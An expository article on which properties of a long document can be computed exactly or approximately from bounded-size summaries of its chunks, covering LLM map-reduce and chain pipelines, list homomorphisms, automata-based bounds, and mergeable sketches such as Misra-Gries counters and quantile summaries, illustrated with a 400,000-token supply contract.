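# Which properties of a long document can be computed from short summaries of its parts

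## Reading a long document in pieces

When a document is too long for one reader, several readers can each read one part and write a short note on it. Someone who has not seen the text then judges the whole document from the notes. Programs built on large language models (the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) now process books, case files and code this way. The method works well for some questions and badly for others, often because the notes are too short to contain the information needed, however skilled the readers are. Computer scientists have studied when this happens for decades, mostly with data sets and strings of bits rather than documents, and have proved much of what they know about it.

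A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and its context window is the largest number of tokens it can take in at once. Texts were originally split up because windows were small. When Chang, Goyal and colleagues (2023) studied book summarisation in *BooookScore*, GPT-4 had a window of about 8,000 tokens, and the books in their collection averaged 190,000. Windows are now much larger, but there are other reasons to split a text. Chen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Design and Analysis of LLM-Based Algorithms*, point out that a model's accuracy at retrieval or summarisation typically falls as the text gets longer, even if the text fits the window, and that several models can save time by reading pieces simultaneously. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?*, show that beyond some length a group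 of weak models reading pieces must beat one strong model reading everything, provided that the strong model's loss grows faster than linearly with length while the loss per piece stays bounded. Whether models meet this condition has to be tested. The paper tested it on models from 2024, and the length beyond which splitting is better may well have changed since.

### Chunks, messages and layouts

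A *chunk* is one contiguous piece of the document. One reader, a person or a model, reads each chunk and passes on a *message*, which is a text or bit string of bounded size. The *bandwidth* is the maximum size of one message, in bits or tokens. The *combiner* computes the answer from the messages without seeing the document's text. The *layout* specifies who sends messages to whom.

In a *flat* layout, every reader writes directly to the combiner. Suppose the document is a long list of numbers and the task is to find the second-smallest. Each reader has to send the two smallest numbers in its chunk, and the combiner picks the second-smallest of everything it receives. If each reader sent only the second-smallest number in its chunk, the combiner would never receive the smallest ones, and one of those could be the answer. A good message therefore need not answer the original question. Xu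 and colleagues use this example to explain why their system has a separate "planner" model, which rewrites the task before the readers see it.

A *tree* layout merges the messages in pairs or groups into new messages of limited size, then merges those, and so on until one is left. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI, 2021) used such a tree to summarise novels. A model summarised short passages, then summarised the joined summaries of (typically) ten to thirteen neighbouring passages, and continued upwards until one summary covered the book. Each summary was capped at between 128 and 384 tokens, depending on its level in the tree. A flat layout can also become a tree when the messages are too long to combine at once. In *LLM×MapReduce* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2024), the combiner is a language model with a limited window, and if the messages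 together overflow that window, an extra stage compresses them group by group until they fit.

In a *sequential* layout, each reader passes a running summary to the next. *Chain of Agents* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) gives each reader the question, a chunk and the previous reader's message, and a final model answers from the last message alone. Suppose the question is "In which town does the supplier's parent company have its seat?", and chunk 2 names the parent company while chunk 7 gives its address. The reader of chunk 7 already has the name, so it recognises the address as relevant. If the readers worked independently, the reader of chunk 7 would not have the name, and Zhang and colleagues cite this as an argument against trees. But the advantage depends on the order of the facts, because a reader that saw the address before the name would have no reason to keep the address.

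Real systems mix these forms. Wu and colleagues gave their model earlier summaries from the same level along with each new passage, so their tree was partly sequential. Chang and colleagues compared a tree ("hierarchical merging") with a running summary ("incremental updating"), using chunks of 4,096 tokens and summaries of at most 1,200 tokens. *BookAsSumQA* (2025) adopts both methods, with chunks of, for example, 2,048 tokens.

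### The question, stated exactly

Write the document as x and its chunks as x₁, …, xₙ. The reader of chunk i applies some rule sᵢ and sends the message mᵢ = sᵢ(xᵢ), which has at most b bits. In the flat layout the combiner applies a rule g to all the messages, and the scheme computes a property f of the document if

g(s₁(x₁), …, sₙ(xₙ)) = f(x) for every document x.

For which functions f do messages of b bits per chunk suffice, however long the document is? Both the number of chunks and their length may grow while b stays fixed, though b is usually allowed to grow like the logarithm of the document's length, since writing down a number up to N takes about log₂ N bits. For a tree, a rule that combines two messages into one of at most b bits replaces g. For a sequential layout, an update rule turns the running message and the next chunk into a new running message.

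This definition is generous in that the readers and the combiner can agree on their rules beforehand, the readers know which f they are working for, and all of them have unlimited intelligence and computing time. A proof that b bits do not suffice therefore holds for every model, present or future, with the same bandwidth. A proof that b bits suffice does not guarantee that an actual reader will succeed, because it may still miscount. The definition is also strict, because the scheme must be right on every document. A negative result means that every scheme fails on some document, but it does not show how often such documents occur in practice. A weaker definition would allow approximate answers or a small probability of error.

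Xu and colleagues separate this question from ordinary mistakes by writing the score of a chunked system, relative to a perfect answer, as a product of three ratios. The task ratio is what the best available combiner would achieve if every reader sent the best message that the size limit allows. The aggregator ratio measures how far the actual combiner falls short of the best one on those same messages, and the model ratio measures what is lost when real readers send imperfect messages instead. Better models can raise the last two ratios. The question about f and b concerns the task ratio, and if that is low, the system stays below the optimum however good its models are.

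Rizvi-Martel, Bhattamishra and colleagues (2026), in *Benefits and Limitations of Communication in Multi-Agent Reasoning*, give another formal version of the setting. They split an input of N symbols equally among w agents, make one the manager, and count how many one-symbol messages the agents must send. The agents may also send one another queries, which the scheme above does not allow. Even so, the number of messages needed depends heavily on the task. Looking up the value stored under a given key takes a constant number of messages, however many agents there are, but tracking a state through a long series of changes can take more messages as the number of agents grows.

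### A contract in 100 chunks

The example throughout is a supply contract that runs to 400,000 tokens, including all its schedules and annexes. It is split into 100 chunks of 4,000 tokens, and each reader may send at most 200 tokens.

To compare these sizes with results about bits, suppose the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens. Each token then conveys at most log₂ 100,000 ≈ 16.6 bits, which gives the following upper limits.

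| | Tokens | Bits, at most (about) |
|---|---|---|
| One message | 200 | 3,320 |
| One chunk | 4,000 | 66,400 |
| All 100 messages, as a flat combiner receives them | 20,000 | 332,000 |
| Half the contract | 200,000 | 3,320,000 |
| The whole contract | 400,000 | 6,640,000 |

Contract prose is far more predictable than a random string of tokens, so the text and the messages both contain less information than random strings of the same length would. The important quantity here is the ratio of text length to message length. In the flat layout, each message summarizes a text twenty times its length, so the combiner receives notes totaling a twentieth of the contract's length.

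The other layouts compress more. In a tree that merges messages in pairs, the last merge takes in two messages that together stand for all 100 chunks, so at least one of them stands for 50 chunks or more. That message has 200 tokens to represent at least 200,000, a ratio of at least a thousand to one. If each merge takes ten messages instead, the last one receives ten messages that each stand for ten chunks, which lowers the ratio to two hundred to one. A sequential layout has no equivalent remedy. After the reader of chunk 50 has finished, all the information later readers get about the first half of the contract is in one message of at most 3,320 bits, and by the last chunk a message of the same size has to cover 99 chunks. Zhang and colleagues write that in their chain the last reader "can read the full input no matter how long the input is". This is true only in the sense that information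 from any chunk *could* reach the last reader, which cannot recover anything an earlier reader left out.

None of these ratios shows whether a particular f can be computed from the messages. A message can be a thousand times shorter than its source text and still contain everything f requires. The size of the answer doesn't show this either. A yes-or-no answer is a single bit, but the messages may need to contain far more than one bit to determine it.

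### Who faces the question

People who build pipelines of language models face this problem most often. The pattern is usually called map and reduce (or map and combine), after a method of processing large data sets on many machines. A "map" step treats each piece separately, and a "reduce" step combines the results. Database engineers had the same problem before language models existed. *A High-Performance Algorithm for Identifying Frequent Items in Data Streams* (2017) gives the example of a company that keeps a separate summary of its data for every hour over several years and merges them when an analyst asks about the whole period. *Moment-Based Quantile Sketches for Efficient High Cardinality Aggregation Queries* (2018) describes how a map step can build such summaries and a reduce step can merge them. Engineers can often prove that a merged summary of numerical data is as accurate as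 one made from the raw data, but with prose they mostly have to test whether merging works. Zhou and colleagues identify two problems: dependency, where pieces of evidence in different chunks make sense only together, and conflict, where chunks contradict one another. A year later, *ToM* (2025) still describes processing chunks independently as the major challenge for such pipelines.

The question also matters for *factored cognition*, the proposal to solve a large task by splitting it into small questions, each answered by someone who sees only a little context. The term comes from the non-profit research organisation Ought, whose *Factored Cognition* introduces the idea with a thought experiment. You have fifteen minutes to answer a hard question, but you may delegate up to 100 tasks to fast copies of yourself, who also have fifteen minutes each. In the next version, each copy has 100 assistants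 of its own. Continuing this without end gives *HCH*, a recursive acronym for "humans consulting HCH", which the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed as a model of a person's considered judgment. Beth Barnes, on the podcast AXRP (2021), explains it as the answer a human would give if they could put sub-questions to copies of themselves, who could do the same, and so on. For AI safety, the hope is that people might supervise work too large for any of them to check by each checking a small step. Wu and colleagues built their book summariser to test that hope, using human raters who judged summaries without having read the books. They concluded that which tasks allow such a decomposition "remains an open problem". In a 2018 talk, Ought observed that nobody can ask a plain-text question about why a character in a novel crashed the car, because the novel does not fit into the question.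 It proposed pointers, which let a person refer to a text without copying it out. How much each participant should be allowed to read and write is still debated.

### Four questions about the contract

*How many payment clauses does the contract contain?* We assume every cut falls between two clauses, so no clause is split between two readers (Chang and colleagues similarly ended every chunk at the end of a sentence). Each reader counts the payment clauses in its chunk and sends the number to the combiner, which adds the numbers. A chunk of 4,000 tokens cannot hold more than 4,000 clauses, so 12 bits are enough for each count.

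*Does any clause mention arbitration?* Here one bit per chunk will do.

*Do any two clauses conflict?* Suppose a clause in chunk 7 requires delivery within 30 days and an annex in chunk 83 allows 45 for the same goods. Neither reader sees anything wrong, because the conflict is a *cross-chunk property*, one that depends on how the contents of different chunks relate. The combiner can notice the conflict if both messages include the delivery period, but a chunk may contain far more dates, prices, definitions and exceptions than 200 tokens can list, and neither reader knows which of them another chunk contradicts. A conflict could lie in any of 4,950 pairs of chunks. Zhou and colleagues have each reader attach a confidence score to its answer, which helps the combiner choose between rival answers to a known question, but that is a different task from finding a contradiction nobody suspects.

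*Is something missing that the contract needs?* The contract might lack a clause on who bears the loss if the goods are destroyed in transit. If someone asks about that clause, the readers can look for it just as they looked for arbitration. But if nobody has written down what the contract should contain, no function f of the text alone can give the answer, because the same 400,000-token contract could be complete for one buyer and defective for another with different needs.

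## Properties that combine exactly from small summaries

Readers can count the contract's payment clauses separately because the count for two neighbouring chunks is the sum of their own counts. The same is true of longer runs of chunks, so the counts can be added in any grouping without changing the total. Many other properties can be combined this way, but readers often have to send more than the answer for their own chunk.

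### Exact composition

Write xy for the text x followed directly by the text y. A property f *composes exactly* if there are a summary rule s, a merge ⊙ and a final rule r such that, for all texts x and y,

s(xy) = s(x) ⊙ s(y) and f(x) = r(s(x)).

The first equation means that merging two messages gives exactly the message that one reader would have sent after reading both chunks. The second means that the combiner can get the answer from the summary. Gibbons (1996), in *The Third Homomorphism Theorem*, calls a rule that satisfies the first equation a *list homomorphism*. A list here is any finite sequence, such as the clauses of a contract.

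The merge has to be associative, meaning that grouping doesn't change the result. This follows from the first equation, since (s(x) ⊙ s(y)) ⊙ s(z) and s(x) ⊙ (s(y) ⊙ s(z)) both equal s(xyz). A flat combiner, a tree and a sequential chain therefore all produce the same final message. The order of the chunks can still matter. One of Gibbons's examples is the function that returns the first element of a list, where the merge keeps only the left value. To find which party the contract names first, the combiner can group the messages in any way but must keep them in order.

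For four simple questions about the contract, each reader's own answer is already a sufficient summary.

| Question | Message | Merge | Message if the chunk has nothing relevant | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How many payment clauses are there? | Their number | Add | 0 | 12 for one chunk, 19 for the whole contract |
| What do the fixed fees add up to? | Their sum | Add | 0 | 30, for totals up to a billion dollars |
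| What is the longest notice period? | The longest in the chunk | Keep the larger | "None" | 12, for periods up to 4,000 days |
| Does any clause mention arbitration? | Yes or no | "Yes" if either is "yes" | No | 1 |

In a tree, the messages near the top cover more text, so a count needs a few more bits there.

Gibbons also states an older result, the first homomorphism theorem, which explains why these cases fit the map-and-reduce pattern. A function is a list homomorphism exactly when it can be computed by processing each element separately and then merging the results. An exact summary therefore doesn't depend on where the document is cut, as long as no cut splits an element.

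### When the answers themselves do not merge

Suppose the prices in one chunk average $10 and those in the next average $20. The average over both is $15 if the chunks contain the same number of prices, but $11 if the first contains nine and the second contains one, so the overall average can't be computed from the two averages alone. If each reader sends the sum and the number of its prices, the combiner can add up the sums, add up the counts, and divide the total sum by the total count.

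The second-smallest number, which Xu and colleagues use to explain their planner, needs a similar repair. Ji, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Decomposition-Based Synthesis for Applying Divide-and-Conquer-Like Algorithmic Paradigms*, work through the lists [1, 3, 5] and [2, 4, 6]. Their second-smallest numbers are 3 and 4, while the second-smallest of all six numbers is 2. Now replace the 2 by a 0. The two messages are still 3 and 4, but the right answer is now 1, so no merge of these messages can be right both times. Adding the smallest number of each chunk is enough. If the left chunk has smallest number m and second-smallest t, and the right chunk has m′ and t′, the merged values are

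smallest = min(m, m′)
second-smallest = min(t, t′, max(m, m′)).

For the original lists, the second line gives min(3, 4, max(1, 2)) = 2. Farzan and Nicolet (2017), in *Synthesis of Divide and Conquer Parallelism for Loops*, report that many undergraduates in an elementary algorithms class routinely leave out the last term and take the smaller of t and t′, which here would be 3. So a good message can still lead to a wrong answer if the combiner merges it badly.

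Farzan and Nicolet also discuss checking whether a list is sorted. Suppose we want to know whether the contract's delivery dates appear in chronological order. Two chunks can each be in order while the second starts with an earlier date than the last one in the first. Each reader therefore reports one bit for whether its chunk is in order, plus the chunk's first and last dates, and the combiner also compares the dates on either side of each cut. These summaries are enough to check the order exactly, even though it is a cross-chunk property that no chunk alone can confirm.

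Sometimes the item missing from a summary has no obvious connection to the question. For example, a list might record payments and refunds, and the question might be the largest total over any stretch that runs to the end of the list (or zero, if every such total is negative). Farzan and Nicolet call this the maximum tail sum. It is 4 for [1, 3] and 5 for both [−2, 5] and [0, 5]. But it is 7 for [1, 3, −2, 5] and 9 for [1, 3, 0, 5], so the chunks' tail sums alone do not determine the result. If each reader also sends the sum of its whole chunk, the combined tail sum is the larger of two numbers: the right chunk's tail sum, and the right chunk's total plus the left chunk's tail sum. This gives max(5, 3 + 4) = 7 for the first list and max(5, 5 + 4) = 9 for the second. A single reader going through the list from left to right does not need the total.

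Balanced parentheses also have a small summary, though it takes more thought to find. A chunk may open a parenthesis that a later chunk closes, so a chunk that does not balance on its own is no sign of a mistake. Within a chunk, cross out every pair that matches. What remains is a run of closing parentheses followed by a run of opening ones, and the reader sends the lengths of the two runs as (a, b). If the next chunk has (c, d), then the b open parentheses meet c closing ones, and as many pairs as possible cancel:

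(a, b) ⊙ (c, d) = (a + c − min(b, c), b + d − min(b, c)).

Whether a document's parentheses balance can be computed from two numbers per chunk, the counts of unmatched closing and unmatched opening parentheses. For example, "(()(" gives (0, 2) and ")))(" gives (3, 1). Merging them cancels two pairs and leaves (1, 1), the same result as for the combined text "(()()))(". The document balances if the final result is (0, 0). The difference between the numbers of opening and closing parentheses is not enough, because ")(" has one of each and does not balance. For a chunk with up to 4,000 parentheses, the two counts fit into 24 bits. With several types of bracket, the summary must also record the order of the unmatched ones.

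Programs can find some of these enlarged summaries automatically. Farzan and Nicolet's tool derives the extra values from the code of a loop that goes through the list once. AutoLifter, by Ji and colleagues, does not require the original program to have this form. It splits the search into subtasks and solves them one by one, using the part of the solution it finds first (the extra values, for example) to find the rest. It solved 82 of 96 tasks, in about 20 seconds each on average. Both tools need an existing program that computes f from the whole input, and nobody has written one for most questions about prose.

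### The smallest possible summary

Suppose two possible versions of a chunk, u and v, have the same summary, but some text p before the chunk and q after it make the answers differ, so that f(puq) ≠ f(pvq). The combiner receives the same summaries for both documents, so it must be wrong about one of them. Two chunks can therefore share a summary only if swapping one for the other never changes the answer, whatever the surrounding text. Mathematicians call the relation between chunks that are interchangeable in this way the *syntactic congruence* of f.

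The converse holds too. Two chunks belong to the same class if swapping one for the other never changes the answer, whatever text surrounds them. Suppose each reader sends only the name of its chunk's class. If u and u′ share a class, and v and v′ share a class, then replacing u by u′ in puvq leaves the answer unchanged for any p and q, and so does replacing v by v′ afterwards. Hence uv and u′v′ share a class, so the classes of two neighbouring chunks determine the class of the combined text. Gibbons proves more generally that a rule s has a merge exactly when swapping chunks for others with equal summaries never changes the summary of the whole. If there are K classes, ⌈log₂ K⌉ bits per chunk are enough, and in the flat layout every exact scheme needs at least that many (⌈ ⌉ means rounding up).

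For the arbitration question there are two classes, chunks that mention it and chunks that do not, so one bit is optimal. For the average, each combination of sum and count is a separate class. The readers cannot drop the count, because two chunks with equal averages but different counts give different results when a neighbour has a different average. For parentheses, if two chunks have different pairs of numbers, the surrounding parentheses that exactly balance the one with fewer unmatched closing parentheses (or either one, if they tie) leave the other unbalanced, so no summary smaller than the two numbers will work.

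A yes-or-no question can also have many classes. Suppose the question is whether more clauses favour the buyer than the seller. If each reader reports only which side is ahead in its chunk, a chunk with ten clauses for the buyer and one for the seller counts as much as a chunk with two for the seller and one for the buyer. The readers must also report the size of the lead. *Lost in Transmission* (Schnabel, Tomlinson and colleagues, 2025) studies the problem of deciding whether a string of n zeros and ones has a majority of ones. It shows that ⌈log₂ n⌉ bits about the first part of the string suffice, and that the number of bits needed grows at least in proportion to log n, even if whoever reads the rest may look up √n of the earlier symbols individually.

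No text comes before the first chunk of a document, so its reader only has to distinguish two versions of it if some *continuation* makes the answers differ. That usually leaves fewer classes. The same applies to the running summary in a sequential layout, which always describes everything from the beginning up to some point. The Myhill–Nerode theorem, a standard result about formal languages, shows that the number of these classes stays finite, however long the text gets, exactly when a finite automaton can test the property.

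### Three bits for a prefix, 24 for a middle chunk

A finite automaton has a fixed set Q of internal states. It starts in one of them and reads a text one symbol at a time, moving to a new state that depends only on the current state and the symbol. Its final state determines whether the answer is yes or no. The state reached after a prefix is all the automaton needs to continue, so a reader can summarise any prefix in ⌈log₂ |Q|⌉ bits, where |Q| is the number of states. Schnabel and colleagues use this to show that a fixed bandwidth is enough for any given automaton. They add that, for any fixed bandwidth, infinitely many automata need more.

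The reader of a middle chunk doesn't know which state the automaton will be in when it reaches the chunk, so the reader has to report the ending state for each possible starting state. This map takes at most |Q| log₂ |Q| bits, and the combiner merges two neighbouring messages by applying the first map and then the second. If the automaton has no superfluous states, two chunks are interchangeable exactly when they produce the same map.

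For instance, suppose the contract's amendments switch three terms on and off: exclusivity, a price cap and a right of early termination. There are 2³ = 8 combinations, so |Q| = 8 and three bits describe which terms are in force after any prefix. A reader who works independently on chunk 50 may need 8 × 3 = 24 bits, three for each combination that could have been in force at the start of the chunk. The last reader needs at most 8 bits, one for each starting combination, to record whether the final answer is yes or no.

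The 24 bits are a maximum, and 5 are enough if every amendment unconditionally switches one term on or off. A chunk can then only turn each term on, turn it off or leave it unchanged, which gives 27 possible maps. All 24 bits can be needed when an amendment's effect depends on the combination of terms already in force ("if exclusivity applies and the price cap does not, then …"). There are 8⁸ = 2²⁴ maps from eight states to eight states, and for some automata, each of these maps is the effect of some chunk.

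The gap grows with the size of the automaton. At the contract's bandwidth of about 3,320 bits, a running summary can track any automaton with up to 2³³²⁰ states, while independent readers are guaranteed to handle any automaton only up to about 380 states. Running summaries are smaller but take longer to produce, because each reader must wait for the one before. Readers who work at the same time need larger summaries because they have to prepare for every state in which their chunk might begin.

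### Reading from both ends

If a summary has a merge, a reader can keep it up to date in either direction, merging each new element's summary on the right when reading left to right, or on the left when reading right to left. The third homomorphism theorem is the converse, which is much less obvious. If a reader can keep the same summary s up to date in both directions, then s has a merge, so readers can summarize chunks separately and merge the results in any grouping. Gibbons credits the conjecture to Richard Bird and the proof to Lambert Meertens, who found it in 1989.

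To prove this, suppose v and x have equal summaries, and so do w and y. A reader going from right to left has the same summary after w as after y, and continues in the same way through v, so s(vw) = s(vy). A reader going from left to right has the same summary after v as after x, and continues in the same way through y, so s(vy) = s(xy). Therefore s(vw) = s(xy), which is Gibbons's condition for a merge to exist.

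Both directions are necessary for a merge. Gibbons gives the longest sorted run at the start of a list as an example of a function without a merge. It is easy to maintain from right to left, because a new number in front extends the run if it is smaller than the run's first number and otherwise forms a new run by itself. It can't be maintained from left to right. The lists [1, 2] and [1, 2, 0] both begin with the run [1, 2], but adding a 3 at the end extends the run only in the first list. The automaton's current state, by contrast, can be updated at the end of a text but not at the beginning, because the effect of a new first clause depends on what the later clauses do to each state. Storing the full map instead of the state makes both directions work, but in the example it raises the size from 3 bits to as much as 24.

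The theorem therefore lets us prove that a merge exists before anyone has found it, by checking two sequential procedures that are often simpler to write. But the merge from the proof is usually impractical. To merge two messages, it makes up a text that fits each one, joins the two texts and summarises the result. Gibbons applies the theorem to sorting, where inserting numbers one at a time works from either end of the list. The resulting merge sorts the joined lists from scratch, and he needs several further steps to turn it into the usual efficient merge, which takes advantage of both lists already being sorted.

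### Tracking a state with many readers

Rizvi-Martel and colleagues work out what resources exact composition requires when the readers are transformers, the type of language model behind current chatbots. They describe state tracking as the task of combining a sequence of N operations from a *finite monoid* into one. A finite monoid is a finite set of operations that can be combined associatively, including one that does nothing. A finite automaton's maps from states to states form such a set, so the result covers every property that a finite automaton can test.

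Suppose w agents each hold a contiguous share of N/w operations, and each agent first combines its own share. Agents 1, 3, 5 and so on then send their results to agents 2, 4, 6 and so on, which combine them with their own. The agents that received results repeat the procedure among themselves until one result is left. This is a parallel prefix sum, a standard method in parallel computing, with composition in place of addition. The *depth* (the longest chain of steps that must happen in sequence) is of order log w + N/w, and the number of messages is of order w. With 400,000 operations, 100 agents need about 4,000 steps within each share and seven rounds of merging, while one agent would need 400,000 steps.

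The total work does not fall. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues prove that even to compute parity (whether a string contains an odd number of ones), the agents must take a total number of steps proportional to N. They also show that the arrangement is nearly optimal whenever every operation can be undone and at least one has an effect. Each agent's share then affects the result, so each must send at least one message, and the depth cannot fall below the order of N/w. The lower bounds on work and depth rest on a limitation of transformers, which must write out their intermediate steps to compute parity. Readers with unlimited computing power could process their chunks in a single step, but they would still have to send the messages.

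An exact merge is only as good as the model that carries it out, and Rizvi-Martel and colleagues calculate how errors build up for parity. If M calls to a model each give the wrong bit with probability ε, independently of one another, the final answer is wrong with probability

(1 − (1 − 2ε)^M) / 2,

because errors cancel in pairs and only an odd number of them changes the result. With 100 readers and 99 pairwise merges, M is 199. An error rate of 1% per call then makes the final answer wrong about 49% of the time, hardly better than tossing a coin, and a rate of 0.1% still makes it wrong about 16% of the time. Parity is an extreme case, since a single mistake always flips the result. A wrong maximum from one chunk often does no harm, because another chunk contains something larger.

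### When the summary is the whole chunk

The definition of exact composition does not limit the size of s(x). If every reader sends its entire chunk and the merge joins the texts, every property composes exactly. Gibbons notes more generally that any rule that gives different texts different summaries has a merge. Schnabel and colleagues call forwarding the whole prefix the "trivial upper bound". Adding to a message until the answers merge will therefore always succeed eventually, so saying that a property composes means little without saying how large the summary has to be.

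Some properties combine exactly but need large summaries. The sorted list of all prices in a contract can be computed exactly by merging the sorted lists from its chunks, but each summary contains as many prices as its chunk does. To find the second-smallest price, each summary needs only the two smallest prices in its chunk, however many prices there are.

For any f, a message of b bits can distinguish at most 2^b classes. If b grows only as the logarithm of the length, the number of classes can grow no faster than a fixed power of the length, as it does for counts, majorities and one type of bracket. A chunk of the contract can be any of about 2⁶⁶⁴⁰⁰ strings of tokens, but its reader can send only about 2³³²⁰ different messages. The flat layout can therefore give an exact answer only if f sorts the strings into no more classes than there are messages.

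## Approximate summaries that can be merged

Computing the exact median price in the contract requires distinguishing far more classes of chunks than a message can. Suppose two versions of a chunk contain equally many prices, but their sorted lists differ at some position. If the rest of the contract contains the right numbers of very low and very high prices, the contract's median is the price at that position, so the two versions give different medians. Each reader therefore has to send its whole list of prices in some form. For a schedule of 400 prices, in whole dollars up to a billion, this takes about 9,000 bits, nearly three times the size of a message. Counting distinct items exactly has a similar problem, because a reader doesn't know which of its items also appear in other chunks.

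If the median only has to be approximate, the message doesn't have to grow with the length of the contract. Let n be the number of prices in the contract, and let the *rank* of a price be the number of prices at or below it. Suppose the combiner may return any price whose rank differs from the true median's by at most 1% of n. Someone who had all n prices could then send just 50 of them, at ranks 1%, 3%, 5% and so on up to 99% of n, because every other rank is at most 1% of n away from one of these. A tolerance of ε needs about 1/(2ε) prices, so greater precision requires more of them, and an exact answer again takes a number of prices proportional to n.

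Some properties need much more memory to approximate than others. *The space complexity of approximating the frequency moments* (Alon, Matias and Szegedy, 2002) studies the sums F_k = Σ mᵢᵏ, where mᵢ is the number of times item i occurs. F₀ is the number of distinct items and F₁ the total number of items. Memory that grows with the logarithm of the size of the data is enough to approximate F₀, F₁ and F₂, but approximating F_k for k ≥ 6 needs memory that grows as a power of the number of possible items.

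Approximate summaries also have to remain accurate when the combiner merges them. The University of Utah lecture notes *Mergeable Summaries* show that taking the median of several medians can fail to do this. The data sets {1, 2, 3, 8, 9}, {4, 5, 89, 90, 91} and {6, 7, 92, 93, 94} have medians of 3, 89 and 92. The median of those is 89, but the median of all 15 numbers is 8.

### A guarantee that survives every merge

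*Mergeable summaries* (Agarwal, Cormode and colleagues, 2013; first presented in 2012) defines the property that such a merge requires. Let S(D, ε) be any valid summary of a data set D with error parameter ε, and let k(n, ε) be the maximum size of such a summary when D has n items. A summarization method is *mergeable* if some algorithm can turn any two summaries S(D₁, ε) and S(D₂, ε) into a summary S(D₁ ⊎ D₂, ε), where ⊎ pools the two data sets and keeps repeated items.

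The merged summary has the same error bound ε as its inputs, and its size limit is still k, now for the pooled data. The combiner can therefore merge it again, any number of times and in any grouping. Exact composition required the merged message to be identical to the one a single reader would have sent. Here a data set can have many valid summaries, and different groupings may produce different ones as long as each is within the error bound. The definition treats a document as an unordered collection, so it suits questions about prices or names better than questions about whether parentheses balance.

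Earlier methods often lost accuracy at each merge. Agarwal and colleagues report that one well-known way of merging two quantile summaries could double the error from ε to 2ε. To guarantee a limit on the final error, a designer had to know the number of rounds of merging in advance and start with more accurate, and therefore larger, summaries.

Mergeability is also a stronger requirement than working in a single pass, which only requires adding one item at a time to a running summary. *One-way mergeability* falls between the two: it only covers merges in which at least one of the two inputs comes straight from the data. Any quantile summary that can be updated item by item has this weaker property. The combiner treats each incoming message as a list of approximate prices and adds them to its running summary. If the running summary has error parameter ε₁ and the messages have error parameter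 ε₂, the final rank error is at most (ε₁ + ε₂)N for N total prices, regardless of the number of messages. A flat combiner can therefore process the contract's 100 messages one after another. In a tree, the higher merges join two summaries that both came from earlier merges, so the argument no longer applies.

Agarwal and colleagues cite a 2008 result by Feldman and colleagues about exact computation. If a deterministic one-pass algorithm computes a function that does not depend on the order of its inputs, a merging scheme can compute it too, in little space though possibly very slowly. The result does not cover problems with several correct outputs. Approximation usually creates such problems, so approximate summaries need separate proofs that they can be merged.

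### Which parties does the contract name most often?

Misra and Gries published a method for this in 1982 that uses k counters. A reader goes through the mentions of parties one by one. If the party already has a counter, the reader adds 1 to it. If not, the reader gives the party a free counter, set to 1. If no counter is free, the reader subtracts 1 from all k counters, frees those that reach zero, and ignores the new mention.

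Merging two such summaries starts with adding the counters that belong to the same party, which leaves up to 2k counters. The merge then subtracts the (k+1)-th largest counter from all of them and drops those at or below zero. The table shows a merge with k = 3. Its counters come from the University of Utah's example, and the parties and mentions are invented to match them.

| Party | Mentions in chunk A | Counter A | Mentions in chunk B | Counter B | Sum of counters | After subtracting 2 | All mentions |
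|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 7 |
| Buyer | 1 | – | 5 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Guarantor | 4 | 3 | 0 | – | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Insurer | 0 | – | 3 | 2 | 2 | – | 3 |
| Carrier | 2 | 1 | 1 | – | 1 | – | 3 |
| Total | 10 | 6 | 13 | 9 | 15 | 6 | 23 |

The fourth-largest sum is 2, so the merge subtracts 2 from every sum and keeps three parties. All counts are now too low by 3 or 4. The method guarantees that no count is too low by more than N/(k+1), which is 23/4 = 5.75 here.

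To see why, start with a single chunk. Each round of subtraction cancels k + 1 mentions of different parties: one from each of the k counters, plus the mention that the reader ignored. If n is the number of mentions and n̂ the sum of the counters at the end, there were (n − n̂)/(k+1) such rounds. No party loses more than one mention per round, so no count is too low by more than

(n − n̂)/(k+1).

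Now merge two summaries that satisfy this bound. Adding counters adds their errors, which gives at most (n₁ − n̂₁ + n₂ − n̂₂)/(k+1). Let C be the (k+1)-th largest sum. Subtracting it makes every count too low by at most C more, but it also takes C away from each of the k + 1 largest counters, so the new total n̂₁₂ is at most n̂₁ + n̂₂ − (k+1)C. Hence C ≤ (n̂₁ + n̂₂ − n̂₁₂)/(k+1). Adding this to the previous error makes n̂₁ and n̂₂ cancel, leaving

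(n₁ + n₂ − n̂₁₂)/(k+1).

This is the original bound for the pooled data, and it is at most N/(k+1). In the example it equals (23 − 6)/4 = 4.25. The error doesn't grow with the number of merges because every subtraction removes mentions, and the contract has only N of them.

The grouping can still change the result. For example, with k = 1, three messages might contain party P with count 2, Q with 1 and R with 1. Merging P with Q first leaves P with 1, and merging that with R leaves nothing. Merging Q with R first leaves nothing, so P then keeps its count of 2. P's true count is 2 and the permitted error is 4/2 = 2, so both results are valid.

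If a party's name and count take five tokens, a message of 200 tokens has room for 40 parties. With 20,000 mentions in the contract, each count is too low by at most 20,000/41 ≈ 488, and any party with more mentions than that must appear in the final list. If the contract names at most 40 parties, no subtraction happens and the counts are exact. *A High-Performance Algorithm for Identifying Frequent Items in Data Streams* gives a stronger bound for when a few parties dominate, in which the j most frequent parties are left out of N and k + 1 − j replaces k + 1. This version follows from the bound above, so it also holds after merging. If the buyer and the supplier account for 18,000 of the 20,000 mentions, the error is at most 2,000/39 ≈ 51.

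### What is the median price?

Agarwal and colleagues use a randomized merge for prices. It pools two messages of k prices each, sorts the prices, and keeps those in either the odd or the even positions, depending on a coin toss. Each remaining price then represents two of the pooled prices.

Suppose the two messages contain the prices 10, 20, 30, 80 and 15, 40, 50, 60. When all eight prices are sorted together, the odd positions contain 10, 20, 40, 60 and the even positions contain 15, 30, 50, 80. Three of the eight prices are at most 25. Counting each selected price twice gives an estimate of four from the odd positions and two from the even ones, so each estimate is off by one but their average is correct. For prices up to 35, both selections give the correct count of four.

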